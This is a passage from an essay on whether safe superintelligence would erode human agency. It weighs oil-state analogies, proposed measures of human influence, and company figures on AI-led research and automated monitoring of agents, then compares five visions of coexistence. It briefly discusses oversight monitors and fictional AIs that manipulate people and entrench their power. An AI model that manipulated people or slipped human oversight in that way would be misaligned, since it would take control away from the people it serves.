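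The evidence from resource-rich states is mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle took the money. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt.

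So people who lose their value as taxpayers do not necessarily become poor, but the Omanis, though fortunate, did not govern themselves. Kuwait had both oil wealth and an assertive elected parliament. Its government gets around nine-tenths of its revenue from oil, and most citizens who work have government jobs. When the emir suspended the parliament in May 2024, Kuwaitis could hardly respond by withholding taxes, because they pay no income tax. They lost some of their collective agency without becoming poor, which is close to the possibility that Russell's question leaves open.

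A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. It now gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund.

Political scientists also dispute whether oil generally harms democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts over many decades and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not usually make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did hold back democracy from the 1970s onwards, once governments had taken over the foreign companies that used to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the harm depends on who collects the profits,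 and a government that taxed AI companies heavily would collect much of theirs.

Oil may be a poor guide to AI. Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the oil curse, since an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers and has to plan for the day the oil runs out. They also doubt that fear of revolt would protect people for long, because AI could spot most plots early and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising. But aligned AI would also give every citizen a patient expert adviser, which oil does not. Norway is an encouraging precedent for an established democracy like the invented one, though not a very close one, since labour there still supplies far more than 5% of revenue.

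### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out opposition. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Real societies also contain loops that slow change, because people notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

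Jedlička also points out that expectations can change events. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may revolt, boycott it or elect governments that ban it, long before the prediction could come true. He calls such a disruption a social singularity, and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

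This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the decline as inevitable. But resistance can win a concession without changing much, as when the mathematicians' protest got them an advisory group with no say over OpenAI's pace.

Timing may decide whether resistance works. Dock workers can stop a port from automating while it still needs them, but once machines have replaced them, a strike won't delay any ships. People who see the danger early can use their bargaining power to protect what remains of it, but if each step looks harmless, they may wait until a strike costs the government only 2.5% of a month's revenue. Jedlička therefore gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose all their power without resisting, but weaker reasons to think that late resistance would succeed.

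### Four reasons to expect people to keep control

The first reason matters most here, because Russell's question assumes that the AI is safe. An aligned AI would presumably notice that people were losing influence, tell them, and help them prevent it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* still takes seriously the possibility that people would lose control even if nobody built a power-seeking AI. An insurer's AI could serve the insurer faithfully and warn its managers that the industry was cutting people out, but also tell them that they would go bankrupt if they were the first to stop. Even if the managers of every insurer got this good advice, none could act on it alone.

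They would need an agreement among all the insurers, and AI might be very good at arranging one. It could find terms that everyone preferred to the status quo and check that nobody was cheating. This could help a great deal, provided that the people with most to gain from the change wanted an agreement. An AI could also look after humanity as a whole without waiting for an agreement. People might then be very well off, but the AI would be doing the steering. Even an AI that could only give advice might become too influential. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a formal model in which a person gradually loses the power to pursue her own goals because her adviser is optimising for something else.

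Another reply is that people do not need jobs to have rights. A shareholder can vote at a company's annual meeting without ever having worked there, and a citizen can vote from a hospital bed. But Beren Millidge argues, in an essay cited by Kulveit and colleagues, that owning capital will not be enough to keep people in power. The British aristocracy may be a useful comparison. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the country's land and dominated Parliament. They kept their property rights but lost much of their power as cheap imported grain cut their rents, new industries made other people richer, and the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911.

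The comparison works best for people whose wealth is a house and a pension. Those who own the AI companies are more like the factory owners who overtook the aristocrats, although they too might come to rely on AI to manage what they own. Most people own little or no stock in AI companies. Their rights would depend on voting and on courts that enforced the law against the rich, so it would matter if AI wrote and applied most of the law.

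Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the idea that people have power only while they produce something. Their votes can protect them for decades after employers stop needing them. In most years since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest. Most pensioners do no paid work, but politicians do this for them because older people vote in large numbers. This is good evidence against the cruder versions of the intelligence curse, and it fits Drago and Laine's second reason.

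But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and who have parents they care about, and their government has to stay on good terms with those workers. Nobody knows what happens when almost everyone lives like a pensioner. The politics might be easier, since AI companies could fund generous payments without taking anything from people's wages. Or voters might have no allies with bargaining power if a government stopped listening to them.

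People already leave most things to experts. Few airline passengers could check the pilot's work, yet they do not feel that they have lost control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to AI is not disempowering in itself. But experts are kept in check because other experts can examine them and an employer or a court can remove them. This would be harder if the same AI system flew the planes, investigated the crashes and drafted the safety rules, because a second opinion would come from the same source as the first. Sharma and colleagues also describe how the problem could spread. Teams of people and AI might produce work that departs from what people on their own would value, but do it so efficiently that they outcompete purely human teams. More and more important work would then drift away from human values, even though every team included people.

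### Measuring who is steering

These disagreements would be easier to settle if researchers could measure collective agency. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy, culture and government AI accounts for, for example by estimating AI's share of national income alongside the shares of labour and capital. Such figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. A country where AI did 90% of the work under firm democratic control could look worse than one where AI did 40% and nobody could overrule it.

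Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, deal with this by separating two quantities. The first, *H*, is how much effective influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, *Q*, is the chance that people will avoid losing that influence permanently, given that some hazardous process is under way:

*Q* = 1 − probability of permanent loss, given the process.

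West Germans in 1946 had a low *H*, because foreign armies governed them, but probably a fairly high *Q*, because the occupiers meant to hand power back and many people still knew how to run a country. Conversely, suppose the people of an island win every dispute with the AI that runs their power, water and food supply, but their last human engineers are about to retire. Their *H* is high, but their *Q* may be falling quickly.

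In the invented country, *H* might not change for years after revenue from labour taxes disappeared, because ministers would go on doing what voters asked. *Q* would fall first, since strikes and tax revolts are ways for people to regain influence that someone has taken from them. A government that monitored only whether voters were getting their way would not detect this loss.

Neither quantity has an agreed scale. Sienicki and Sienicki offer them as shorthand, give no estimates, and stress that a low *Q* is a forecast, not proof that people have already lost control for good. *H* also doesn't specify whose influence counts, though a civilisation's collective agency depends as much on how influence is distributed as on the total. If the heads of five companies directed everything AI did, human influence might score close to 1 while eight billion people had no say.

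Researchers could estimate *H* by checking how often public opinion changes what governments do. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes to American policy with surveys of what different groups wanted. Once they allowed for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups, the preferences of average citizens made almost no difference. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most issues, so average citizens often get their way anyway. Repeating such studies every few years could show whether AI was weakening people's influence. The 2014 result also suggests that *H* is already below 1.

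*Q* is harder to estimate because it concerns events that have not happened, but drills would help. A city could run its water supply without AI for a week each year and record what broke. A parliament could reverse one delegated decision and measure how long the change took to reach the people it affected. If the city's week without AI went worse every year, that would be a warning, even if residents were satisfied with their water.

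Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have defined measures of human power that an AI could try to increase, based on how wide a range of goals people can pursue. Like the "empowering" actions Russell describes, this would protect people's options but wouldn't keep people practised at using those options. Someone would also still have to decide how much each person's power counted.

### Who directs research at Anthropic and OpenAI

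AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI directs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, where AI collaborates, or above. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

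In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, and that "people still set our research priorities".

The two statements are compatible, because Claude could lead every task at Anthropic while people chose all the tasks. On that reading, *H* within both companies was still high in September 2026, although choosing priorities is worth less if people can't tell whether the work follows them. The figures on supervision are more worrying. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one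 in 2,000, reached a person. That may be enough if the automated filters work well, but people are relying on those filters to choose which transcripts they see.

All these numbers come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. But *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes what outsiders get as "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Outside review can find serious problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed what Anthropic had said about automated research in an earlier risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence. METR's review came out in May, so it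 did not cover the September index.

Even if the figures are accurate, at most a few thousand employees set research priorities at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public did not choose them. By September 2026 their decisions could affect everyone's future, but a voter in Lagos or Leeds had almost no way to influence them. That voter's low *H* had little to do with how much Claude led.

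## Proposed forms of coexistence

Russell complains that nobody can describe a future that people could vote for. William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like, and that the current vision of it was "just a void".

Novelists, engineers and philosophers have described many futures in which humans and superintelligent AI coexist. Five are worth comparing because each gives superintelligence a different role. It could run everything, only answer questions, stay out of certain places, become part of people, or trade with them.

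### Benevolent stewardship

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligences called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where people live. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of such proposals, the heads of AI companies often cite the novels as a picture of success.

The Minds can make so much of everything that the Culture has no use for money. Its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health, and glands in their brains supply pleasant drugs on demand. They can study, travel, throw parties or do nothing. They vote, even on whether to go to war, and one faction breaks away from the Culture over a war it opposes. Most people alive today would be enormously better off living there. A refugee in a camp in Bangladesh would gain safety, health and the freedom to leave.

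Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects in *Amputation of Destiny* that the Culture's people are no longer its main characters. He compares them to the four children in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The children are supposed to save Narnia, but the lion Aslan musters the army and defeats the witch, and could have managed without them. Yudkowsky asks his readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom with no Minds to take the leading role. If they would, he says, the Minds are a drawback they accept for the sake of the good life.

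In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent AIs called Minds make most of the decisions that matter. People can object to this for reasons other than vanity. A tram driver in Glasgow in 1910 did not shape history either, and he may not have minded, but the people who made the decisions were human, and he could join a union and put pressure on them. In *The Player of Games*, a bored champion named Gurgeh travels to a distant empire to play in its great tournament. He has a thrilling few years but very little say in their purpose, because the Minds have manipulated him into going and are using him, without his knowledge, to bring the empire down.

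The Culture does badly on competence too. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. He also finds it odd that people who live for four centuries don't seem to get any cleverer.

Banks saw the problem of purpose himself. He wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless", and he gave its people the job of helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this fails because a Mind could do the same work better and faster, which is the same problem the medical researcher faces. He adds that rescuing people can't give life a lasting meaning, since one day there will be nobody left to rescue. This second objection seems less worrying, because a purpose that takes ten thousand years to run out is good enough for anyone living now.

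One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people do need the Minds, because without them some human would eventually seize power and ruin things for everyone else. That would be a real benefit, and the argument resembles Luck's case for accepting a power that interferes only when it should. But the Minds would then be the only check on themselves. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* argues that the Culture has permanently fixed the values of the Minds present at its founding, and that the Minds keep their position through strength and surveillance. This is an inference about fictional beings, so it proves nothing about real ones. Still, a steward that had preserved the best values of 1840 would seem a tyrant today, and people in 2200 may think the same of one that preserved ours.

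### AI kept as a tool

Perhaps people could have the cures that superintelligent AI develops without also having AI stewards. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich called a tool convivial if people could easily use it, as often or as seldom as they liked, for purposes they had chosen themselves. The telephone qualified because callers could say whatever they wanted to anyone they chose. He criticised transport systems built around cars as a "radical monopoly" because they leave people unable to get to work on foot even if they would rather walk.

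O'Neill and colleagues draw on the idea of convivial technology to argue for "tool-like autonomy-enhancing systems" over agentic AI, which acts on its own. An architect, for example, might use an AI to test her designs for faults, but it would not seek contracts for her on its own. They also propose that society treat AI as a commons.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has worked out what a very capable tool might look like. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions, weighing every theory by how well the data support it:

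probability of an answer = sum, over all theories, of (probability of the theory given the data × probability of the answer if the theory is true).

Suppose an engineer asks the Scientist AI whether a dam would survive a severe flood. The system gives 90% probability to a theory of the soil on which the dam has a 99% chance of holding, and 10% to a theory on which it has a 50% chance. Its answer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. A system that used only the more probable theory would have answered 99%. The Scientist AI has no goal that the dam's survival would advance, so it has no reason to distort the answer. Bengio and his colleagues also want it to estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm, and to block the action if the probability is too high.

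At its best, this arrangement would protect human agency better than any of the others, because people would choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. *Mapping Positive Visions* describes a similar future in which AI tutors and thinking aids extend people's abilities, but people "remain the entities that understand, deliberate, and decide".

It would do less for purpose and competence. The medical researcher would ask for a cure and read it off the screen. Somebody would still have to run the trial and persuade a frightened patient to join it, so people would have more to do than in the Culture. But an answer can also be a complete set of instructions, and a person can use a tool that gives such instructions without understanding much, as a driver who obeys her satnav at every junction may have no idea where she is.

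The larger doubt is whether the arrangement could last. Anyone can turn a machine that answers questions into something like an agent by putting it in a loop. A trading firm could ask the machine which purchase would make the most money, then have a simple program make the purchase, report the result to the machine and ask again. The firm would trade faster than a rival whose staff read every answer first. The leading companies also use AI mainly as agents already, and these would be hard to give up. Anthropic had 30,000 running at once in August 2026.

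Russell's account of a conversation with the head of an AI company supports the pessimistic view. According to Whitworth, the executive called the situation an arms race that no single company could leave, and thought only governments could stop it. He did not expect governments to act until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

Governments have sometimes banned a technology before it was widely used, as they agreed to do in 1995 with lasers designed to blind soldiers. But armies could do without those lasers, whereas a country that gave up AI agents might fall behind in almost everything. Russell's best hope for enforcing safety rules is a chip that checks whether software is safe before running it. Such a chip might also help to enforce a ban on agents, if engineers could define an agent precisely enough for the chip to recognise even one made by asking an AI harmless questions in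 a loop.

### Places and decisions without AI

A less ambitious plan would let AI do as much as people liked in most of the world and keep it out of certain places or decisions. In *Book Review*, Alexander says the only sentences in *Deep Utopia* he liked without reservation were a few about zones where utopia does not apply, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse there cannot call on machines to carry her home.

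This answers the complaint that nothing depends on games. In such a zone, a person's survival might depend on her own skill. Alexander extends the idea to a future version of the Amish, who would farm by hand and go hungry if the corn failed. People who regretted learning too much could also have the knowledge removed and enter a zone where nobody had worked out the perfect training plan for weightlifters.

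He also sees the difficulty that the climber, dying in the crevasse, might shout that she has changed her mind. If a safe word would bring the machines to rescue her, she was never in much danger, but if the law allows zones without a safe word, somebody has to listen to her and do nothing.

There may be a middle ground between guaranteed rescue and no rescue. Climbers today often carry satellite phones, and few people think this has made mountaineering pointless. Rescue could also be allowed but slow. When the yachtsman Tony Bullimore capsized in the Southern Ocean in 1997, he spent about four days inside the upturned hull before the Australian navy reached him. A zone could have human rescuers with ordinary boats, who would come as fast as they could. People there would still be taking a serious risk, but nobody would have to ignore them if they needed help.

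The Amish show that a community can hold out for a long time against technology that everyone around it uses. There are about 400,000 of them in North America, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years because they have large families and most of their children stay. Each church district decides which devices would weaken the community, so a farmer may be allowed to use a neighbour's telephone but not to have one in the house. Few other people decide together in this way which technology to use.

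Their children, however, usually leave school at fourteen, which makes it harder to leave the community. A parent in a future zone could choose to refuse machine medicine for herself, but her daughter with leukaemia would not have made that choice. A decent society would probably send help for the child. Only adults would then live without rescue, and parents would know that what they cared about most was safe whatever they did.

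People could also reserve certain decisions for themselves, rather than places. Alexander mentions that many philosophers have considered politics the most human activity, and that even a utopia would have open questions to argue about, such as whether to allow zones without a safe word. A society might let AI run the water supply but insist that only people decide who becomes a citizen or how to punish a murderer. Some institutions already make decisions in isolation. In 2025, 133 cardinals gave up their phones and stayed behind locked doors until they had elected a pope.

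A rule that only people may decide would work better for a jury of twelve, who can sit in a room together for a week, than for fifty million voters, who would be much harder to isolate from AI. The voters could all ask an AI at home how to vote, and many would be foolish not to if its advice was good. The rule might therefore leave them announcing decisions that machines had made.

Reserved domains serve purpose and competence well for the people who live by them, but they do less for agency because something has to guard the border. *Mapping Positive Visions* raises this problem about any future in which communities go their own way with a right to leave. Whatever protects that right has to be strong enough to protect it against everybody, so nobody can leave the protector's reach. If only a superintelligence could keep other superintelligences out of a farming valley, the farmers would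 be living under a steward, even if they seldom saw it.

### Enhancement and merger

Yudkowsky does not object to minds greater than ours, but he would prefer existing people to grow into them gradually, at whatever pace makes for a good life. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* lists "supercharged biological human brains" as one of four futures that people in the field are working towards, alongside AI helpers, autonomous AIs and not building such AI at all.

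If this worked, it would remove much of the problem. People who could follow a superintelligence's reasoning could check its work, argue with it and notice if it was misleading them. That would ease Rost's worry about governing minds we cannot understand. People would also have a reason to learn, since they could again be the first to discover things.

Biological enhancement may be too slow, though. Even if gene editing could greatly improve people's abilities, the first to benefit would take twenty years to grow up, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. So people who want humans to keep pace with AI usually talk about connecting brains to computers, or eventually copying whole brains into them.

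People who merge with AI may end up contributing little, as happened in chess. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Programs have since improved so much that the human partner adds almost nothing. If a lawyer had an implant that drafted each argument before she was aware of needing one, her clients would be paying for the implant's work. She might feel brilliant, but it is doubtful that the competence would be hers. Her agency would also depend on whether the company that made the implant could update it overnight.

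People would also change at different speeds. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* pointed out that among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind at once, and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as a machine could. Society could forbid anyone to get too far ahead, but the reader found it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others are not ready for it. The restriction seems less odd as a limit on power, since we already stop people from owning private armies, however responsible they are.

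Most people may not want to change themselves very much. *Mapping Positive Visions* cites the writer Gavin Leech, who observes that people mainly use antidepressants, weight-loss drugs and hormones to become more normal. If that continued, a small group might change beyond recognition while the majority became somewhat healthier versions of themselves. The majority would then have to coexist with superintelligent former humans, and Russell's question would arise again.

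Whether enhanced people would still be the people whose civilisation we wanted to preserve depends on how much they changed and in what ways. A man whose memory improves but who still loves his sister and supports the same football team is plainly the same man. A long series of changes is harder to judge. Latin turned into Italian without anyone losing their language on any particular day, yet a Roman of Cicero's time could not have followed Dante. Each generation of enhanced people might endorse the next change, but the last generation might keep nothing that the first had cared about.

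If our descendants merged with machines until hardly anything human was left, that would not necessarily be a tragedy. Few people regret that Latin became Italian. But Russell asked whether superintelligence would vitiate *human* civilisation, and our descendants' civilisation might be magnificent and could still have replaced ours. Limited enhancement would avoid this problem but would leave people well behind the machines.

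### A plural order of voluntary exchange

All the arrangements described so far need somebody to decide on a plan for everyone, or at least to guard a border. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes a world without a central planner, in which many people and AIs with different aims deal with one another by consent. It argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of millions of specialists. It also argues that civilisation serves human interests fairly well because most cooperation in it is voluntary, and that AIs could join on the same terms.

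The main safeguard is that no participant would be large compared with the rest. Anyone who tried to rob or rule the others would meet resistance from all of them, including AIs that benefited from the existing rules. Foresight Institute takes the United States Constitution as a model because it set institutions against one another and aimed more to prevent tyranny than to produce the best possible government. Each person could also have an AI agent to bargain for them. Forty households disturbed by a noisy factory might never manage to negotiate with it today, but their agents could agree in an afternoon on a price for quiet nights.

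People would need something to offer in return. Amodei argues from comparative advantage that even someone who is worse at everything can have something to sell. Suppose an AI can make 2,000 lamps or 1,000 chairs a day, and a man can make one lamp or one chair. The AI gives up two lamps for each chair it makes, while the man gives up only one. If the AI buys his chair for one and a half lamps, each of them gains half a lamp.

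That reasoning takes the man's existence for granted. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* observed that the reasoning fails if humans and machines compete for the same resources. If the land and energy that keep the man alive could run a second AI, that AI would make another thousand chairs a day, and his one chair would not pay for his food. Owning the land protects him. He might live very comfortably on the rent, but he would have little to do, and he would be safe only as long as the AIs respected his ownership.

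The obvious comparison for humans living beside superintelligent AI is orangutans living beside humans. Orangutans have gained almost nothing from the arrangement, whereas humans have gained enormously from trading with one another. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, mostly because people hunted them and cleared their forest. Orangutans can do things that people cannot, but nobody needs to buy those things, and orangutans cannot own forest or take palm oil companies to court.

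Unlike orangutans, people can set the rules before the stronger party arrives. This is a considerable advantage, and Russell's question assumes that the AIs do not simply take what they want. But formal rights may not be enough when one side understands the agreement much better than the other. In 1840 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, while the Māori text, which nearly all of the chiefs signed, used a word closer to "governance". New Zealanders still argue about what the chiefs agreed to. A person who signed a contract with a superintelligence might misunderstand its terms far more badly, unless she had an equally capable adviser that was really on her side.

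This order would give individuals wide freedom over their own affairs. It would do little to keep them competent, because their agents would do the bargaining, and it would leave them to find their own purposes. Its most troubling effect is on collective agency. Foresight Institute counts it as a virtue that such a system "never has to come to an agreement about any one thing". But such a society could not decide together to stop doing something that each member had a private reason to do. Kulveit and colleagues think this is how people would lose influence.

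### What the proposals leave out

None of these futures settles what the AI should aim at when people disagree or do not know what they want. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and act only where those wishes agreed. This might find a better future than anyone has yet imagined. But nobody could easily check the result, and people may want to choose their future as well as have a good one. If the AI found that they did, it should step back and let them choose, and they would again need proposals to choose between.

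*Mapping Positive Visions* finds that most descriptions of a good future also skip the dangerous period before it, when AI capabilities are growing quickly and everyone is competing for advantage. Foresight Institute warns that a country that expected a rival to gain unbeatable AI would have a reason to attack first, even if the rival's AI would never have worked.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society aim for viatopia, an intermediate stage on the way to something close to the best possible future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. MacAskill rejects the search for a perfect society because past utopias usually look dreadful to later generations. He also thinks fixing urgent problems one at a time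 is not enough, since superintelligence would bring too many at once.

Will MacAskill lists some things a society would want whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He would add ways of making decisions that let better arguments win over time. In an interview summarised in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compared the task to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process and left later generations to experiment. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them keep power widely spread.

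Keeping choices reversible seems wiser than committing to a merger with machines or to a society run by AIs, like the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels. It would rule out both an AI steward that nobody can remove and changes to the brain that nobody can reverse. It also gives people a reason to stay capable, because a society that cannot run anything itself has fewer options.

But somebody would have to decide when to stop waiting, and making the world safe enough to wait might itself require permanent decisions about who controls AI. MacAskill's list, which he calls provisional, does not include purpose either. The intermediate state could last for centuries, and the people living in it would still need a purpose. Working out what civilisation is for would be a worthy one, at least for those who enjoy that kind of work.

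### Whether nobody wants this destination

Russell told Whitworth that governments were encouraging a rush towards "a destination that nobody wants to reach". That is literally false, because some company heads and many fans of Banks's novels very much want to reach it. The claim that most people do not want to reach it is more interesting.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about how companies should develop AI that surpasses humans. Only 5% supported the existing course of fast development with little regulation, while 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of about 2,300 adults in Britain for Control AI, another campaign group, 60% favoured a ban on "smarter-than-human"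 AI.

These results show little support for the present race to build superintelligence, but they are less informative about whether people would eventually want it. The 64% combines people who never want it with people who want to wait until it is safe, some of whom may be looking forward to it. Russell's question assumes safety has been achieved, so those looking forward to superintelligence and those who never want it would give opposite answers. Both surveys also came from advocacy organisations, and the wording of a question may sway people who have rarely thought about superintelligence.

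In June 2025, the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, asked 5,023 American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more concerned than excited, the reverse, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. Half expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better.

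Those answers are closer to Russell's worry, since they concern what people will be able to do rather than whether machines will kill them. But they are about AI in ordinary life, and someone who dislikes chatbots in schools might still welcome a world without cancer or night shifts. Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about it, and in South Korea only 16% were.

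To test Russell's claim properly, a pollster would have to describe a world in which AI is safe, has cured most diseases and does all the necessary work, then ask people whether they would want to live in it and whether they would want their grandchildren to grow up in it. People might well answer the two questions differently. None of the polls described here included these questions, and all of them predate the attack on Hugging Face.

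In October 2025 Russell signed a public letter against developing superintelligence too soon. He told Handelsblatt (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026) that the letter did not demand an outright ban, and that AGI should come only once there is a clear way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. In 2025 the public had not given that acceptance, at least in the United States and Britain.
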